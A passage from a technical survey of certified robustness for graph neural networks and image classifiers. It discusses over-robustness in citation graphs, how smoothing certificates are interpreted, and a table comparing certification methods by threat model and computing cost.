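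The feature-only comparison applies only when the attacker changes links. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), where the attacker flips training labels, the feature-only network was the least accurate model and the least robust to small attacks. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies against poisoned node features, and most GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the feature-only network for small to intermediate changes. This was true even where the attack could not affect the feature-only network's training. Links help because a node can use information from neighbours that the attacker has not changed.

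A structural certificate with a low score can still be useful for auditing. Someone who already runs a GNN and accepts some risk for its higher ordinary accuracy may want to know which individual predictions are safe.

### When the label ought to change

A certificate counts every changed prediction within the radius as a failure, but some predictions should change. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a CiteSeer paper on quantum computing labeled "Physics". After computer science papers began to cite it, the GNN changed the label to "Computer Science", which the study treats as correct. A certificate that covered those new citations would have guaranteed that the GNN kept the outdated label.

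In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) compare a classifier with a reference that gives the right label for any version of the graph. An altered graph is an adversarial example if the classifier changes its label but the reference does not. They call it *over-robustness* when the reference changes its label and the classifier keeps its own.

Nobody has such a reference for real citation graphs, so they generated artificial ones with 1,000 nodes in two classes. To match Cora, they linked nodes of the same class with probability 0.63% and nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. Because they know how the graphs were generated, they can calculate each node's most probable class exactly.

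Each link to a node in class A multiplies the odds of A by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each link to a node in class B divides them by 4.2. Missing links hardly affect the odds. If a node has three links to A, one to B and uninformative features, the odds are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Two new links to B make the classes equally likely, and a third makes B 4.2 times as likely as A.

The table shows how often the most probable class changed when Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked a node to others of the opposite class. The features are more informative in each row than in the row above.

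| Best accuracy from features alone | Best accuracy with links | 1 new link | 2 new links | 3 new links | 4 new links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |
| 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 47.0% |
| 97.5% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 9.8% |

Structural certificates can add the most when features alone are weak predictors, but that is also when a few new links most often change the right answer. When the features are strong, the right answer rarely changes, but a classifier that uses only features does almost as well as one that also uses the graph.

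Gosch, Sturm and colleagues found that all the GNNs they tested were over-robust, meaning that the predictions stayed the same even after added links had changed the right label. In one setting with weak features, the attacker could add as many links as a node already had. When the attacker added links to the most similar nodes of the other class, 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the right label had changed. The figure was 11.4% with Nettack, which looks for the most damaging links. On Cora-ML, papers with a single link typically kept their predicted label through more than ten added links. The researchers suspect that many of the most robust predictions there are over-robust, but they can't measure this without a reference for the right label.

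One reply is that the calculation treats new links as genuine evidence. If an attacker forged them, the paper is still about physics and the classifier should keep that label. But a classifier given only the graph can't distinguish forged links from genuine ones, so protecting it against forgeries also makes it less responsive to real changes. The number of changes a certificate should cover therefore depends on how many links an attacker could plausibly forge. A guarantee against 200 changes, all of which may be at a paper with five or six links, is far more than a classifier that uses links as evidence should offer.

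The objection is also weaker for small attacks and for attacks far from the target node. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues found that the same small budgets contain true adversarial examples, in which the GNN misclassifies a node even though its most probable class has not changed. In their artificial graphs, where the classifier knows the labels of all the other nodes, links between those nodes provide no evidence about the target, so a certificate against changes to those links doesn't suppress useful information.

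Combining the graph convolutional network's predictions with label propagation lowered the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, the classifier that always picks the most probable class minimises ordinary errors, adversarial examples and over-robustness at the same time. Whether common GNNs can represent that classifier is an open question. Over-robustness is even less of a problem when comparing models, because strong attacks ranked them in the same order with or without the reference, although the order sometimes changed under weak attacks.

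Later work has also looked for more realistic changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests attacks that add nodes to graphs of how news stories spread, and measures how noticeable the additions are. Graph transformers, which use attention to process graphs, could still fail catastrophically when the changes had to be meaningful. Over-robustness is a reason to choose the threat model carefully, but models can still be vulnerable under a realistic one.

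### What the figure refers to

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over a GNN's predictions on noisy inputs, not to the GNN itself. Comparing it with an analytical certificate therefore means comparing two different classifiers, and possibly two different attackers. Both problems affect the earlier comparison, where the average radius was 2.03 words for smoothing and 16.36 for the certificate by Zügner and Günnemann, whose attacker also had a limit on the number of words changed in each paper. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same limits and with separate noise for additions and deletions. Smoothing then certified slightly more nodes against deleted words and fewer against added ones, so most of the apparent gap came from the noise and the limits.

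Readers can also mistake the share of certified inputs for certified accuracy. Bojchevski and colleagues mostly report the *certified ratio*, which counts every certified node, including misclassified ones.

The failure probability α applies to each input separately, so Levine and Feizi's 0.05 allows an average of up to 500 faulty bounds among 10,000 test images. A stricter guarantee can lower the bound only slightly. With a Bonferroni correction for all 10,000 images, the bound for an MNIST digit with 9,000 of 10,000 votes falls from 0.895 to about 0.886, which is still enough to certify eight pixels. A small α also matters when an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, because each submission draws a new sample and adds another chance of an error.

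The choice of unit can double a certified radius on graphs, just as counting channels instead of pixels can triple one on images. When Bojchevski and colleagues compared their certificate for deleted links with the one by Bojchevski and Günnemann, they counted undirected links, while the older method counted each direction separately. In the older method's units, their radii would be twice the plotted figures. Moving one end of a link to another node counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. The average number of links per node is also ambiguous. Gosch and colleagues list 2.84 for Cora-ML, which is links divided by nodes, but each link has two ends, so the average node has 5.7 neighbours.

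A certificate guarantees nothing outside its threat model. If one certificate covers up to five changed links and another covers up to five changed words, an attacker who changes one link and one word may still succeed. Covering such combined attacks requires a joint certificate, and on Cora-ML the joint version by Bojchevski and colleagues gave slightly weaker guarantees than separate ones.

A small radius doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, as the gap between certificate and attack on MNIST showed. The threat model may also include changes that no attacker could make. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* points out that real adversaries may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges.

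The table lists the assumptions and computing requirements of the main families. A "yes" under clean training data means the guarantee fails if the attacker altered the data before training. The computing requirements were measured on different computers and tasks, so they are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Family | Changes allowed | Models covered | Guarantee | Clean training data assumed? | Running cost |
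|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, including top-k | Any r pixels | Any classifier, as a vote on fragments | Probabilistic | Yes | 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image |
| Partitioned pixels | Any r pixel positions | One small network per set of pixels | Deterministic | No, but labels must be correct | 0.007 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, after up to 17 hours of training |
| Box-NN | Any r pixels | Nearest-box classifier | Deterministic | Yes | Distances to the stored boxes |
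| Bands and masks | One patch of limited size | Any classifier that can handle partial images | Deterministic | Yes | 32 runs for bands, 666 for PatchCleanser |
| Few-pixel verification | Up to about six pixels | Small ReLU networks, unmodified | Deterministic | Yes | Minutes per image on four graphics cards |
| Graph smoothing | Added or deleted links, or words | Any GNN, as a vote on noisy graphs | Probabilistic | Yes | Under 25 minutes for all Cora-ML test nodes |
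| Analysis of GNN equations | Words or links, depending on the method | Graph convolutional networks, or networks linear in PageRank | Deterministic | Yes | From about one run per label to a separate optimisation per node |
| Exact GNN verification | Links from a given list, and features with GNNev | GNNs that use sums, maxima or means | Deterministic | Yes | From under a second to a 300-second limit |
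| Graph voting with one shared GNN | Links, and nodes with AGNNCert | Any GNN, as a vote on parts | Deterministic | Yes | One run per part |
| Graph voting with separate GNNs | Links or training labels, and nodes with PGNNCert | Any GNN with deterministic training | Deterministic | No, within the stated budget | One training run per part, or 6.4 seconds per part for labels on Cora-ML |
| Message interception | All features of r nodes | GNNs of known depth | Probabilistic | Yes | 17 seconds for Cora-ML |
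| Node-aware smoothing | New nodes with few links | Any GNN, as a vote on noisy graphs | Probabilistic | Yes, except in the poisoning variant | Many random copies of the graph |
| Collective certificates | One altered graph for all nodes | Any model with single-node certificates | Same as the underlying certificates | Same as the underlying certificates | An extra 0.29 to 336 seconds on average |
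| Analytical poisoning certificates | Training labels or node features | Infinitely wide networks | Deterministic | No, within the stated budget | At most 100 to 200 training labels for the label version |
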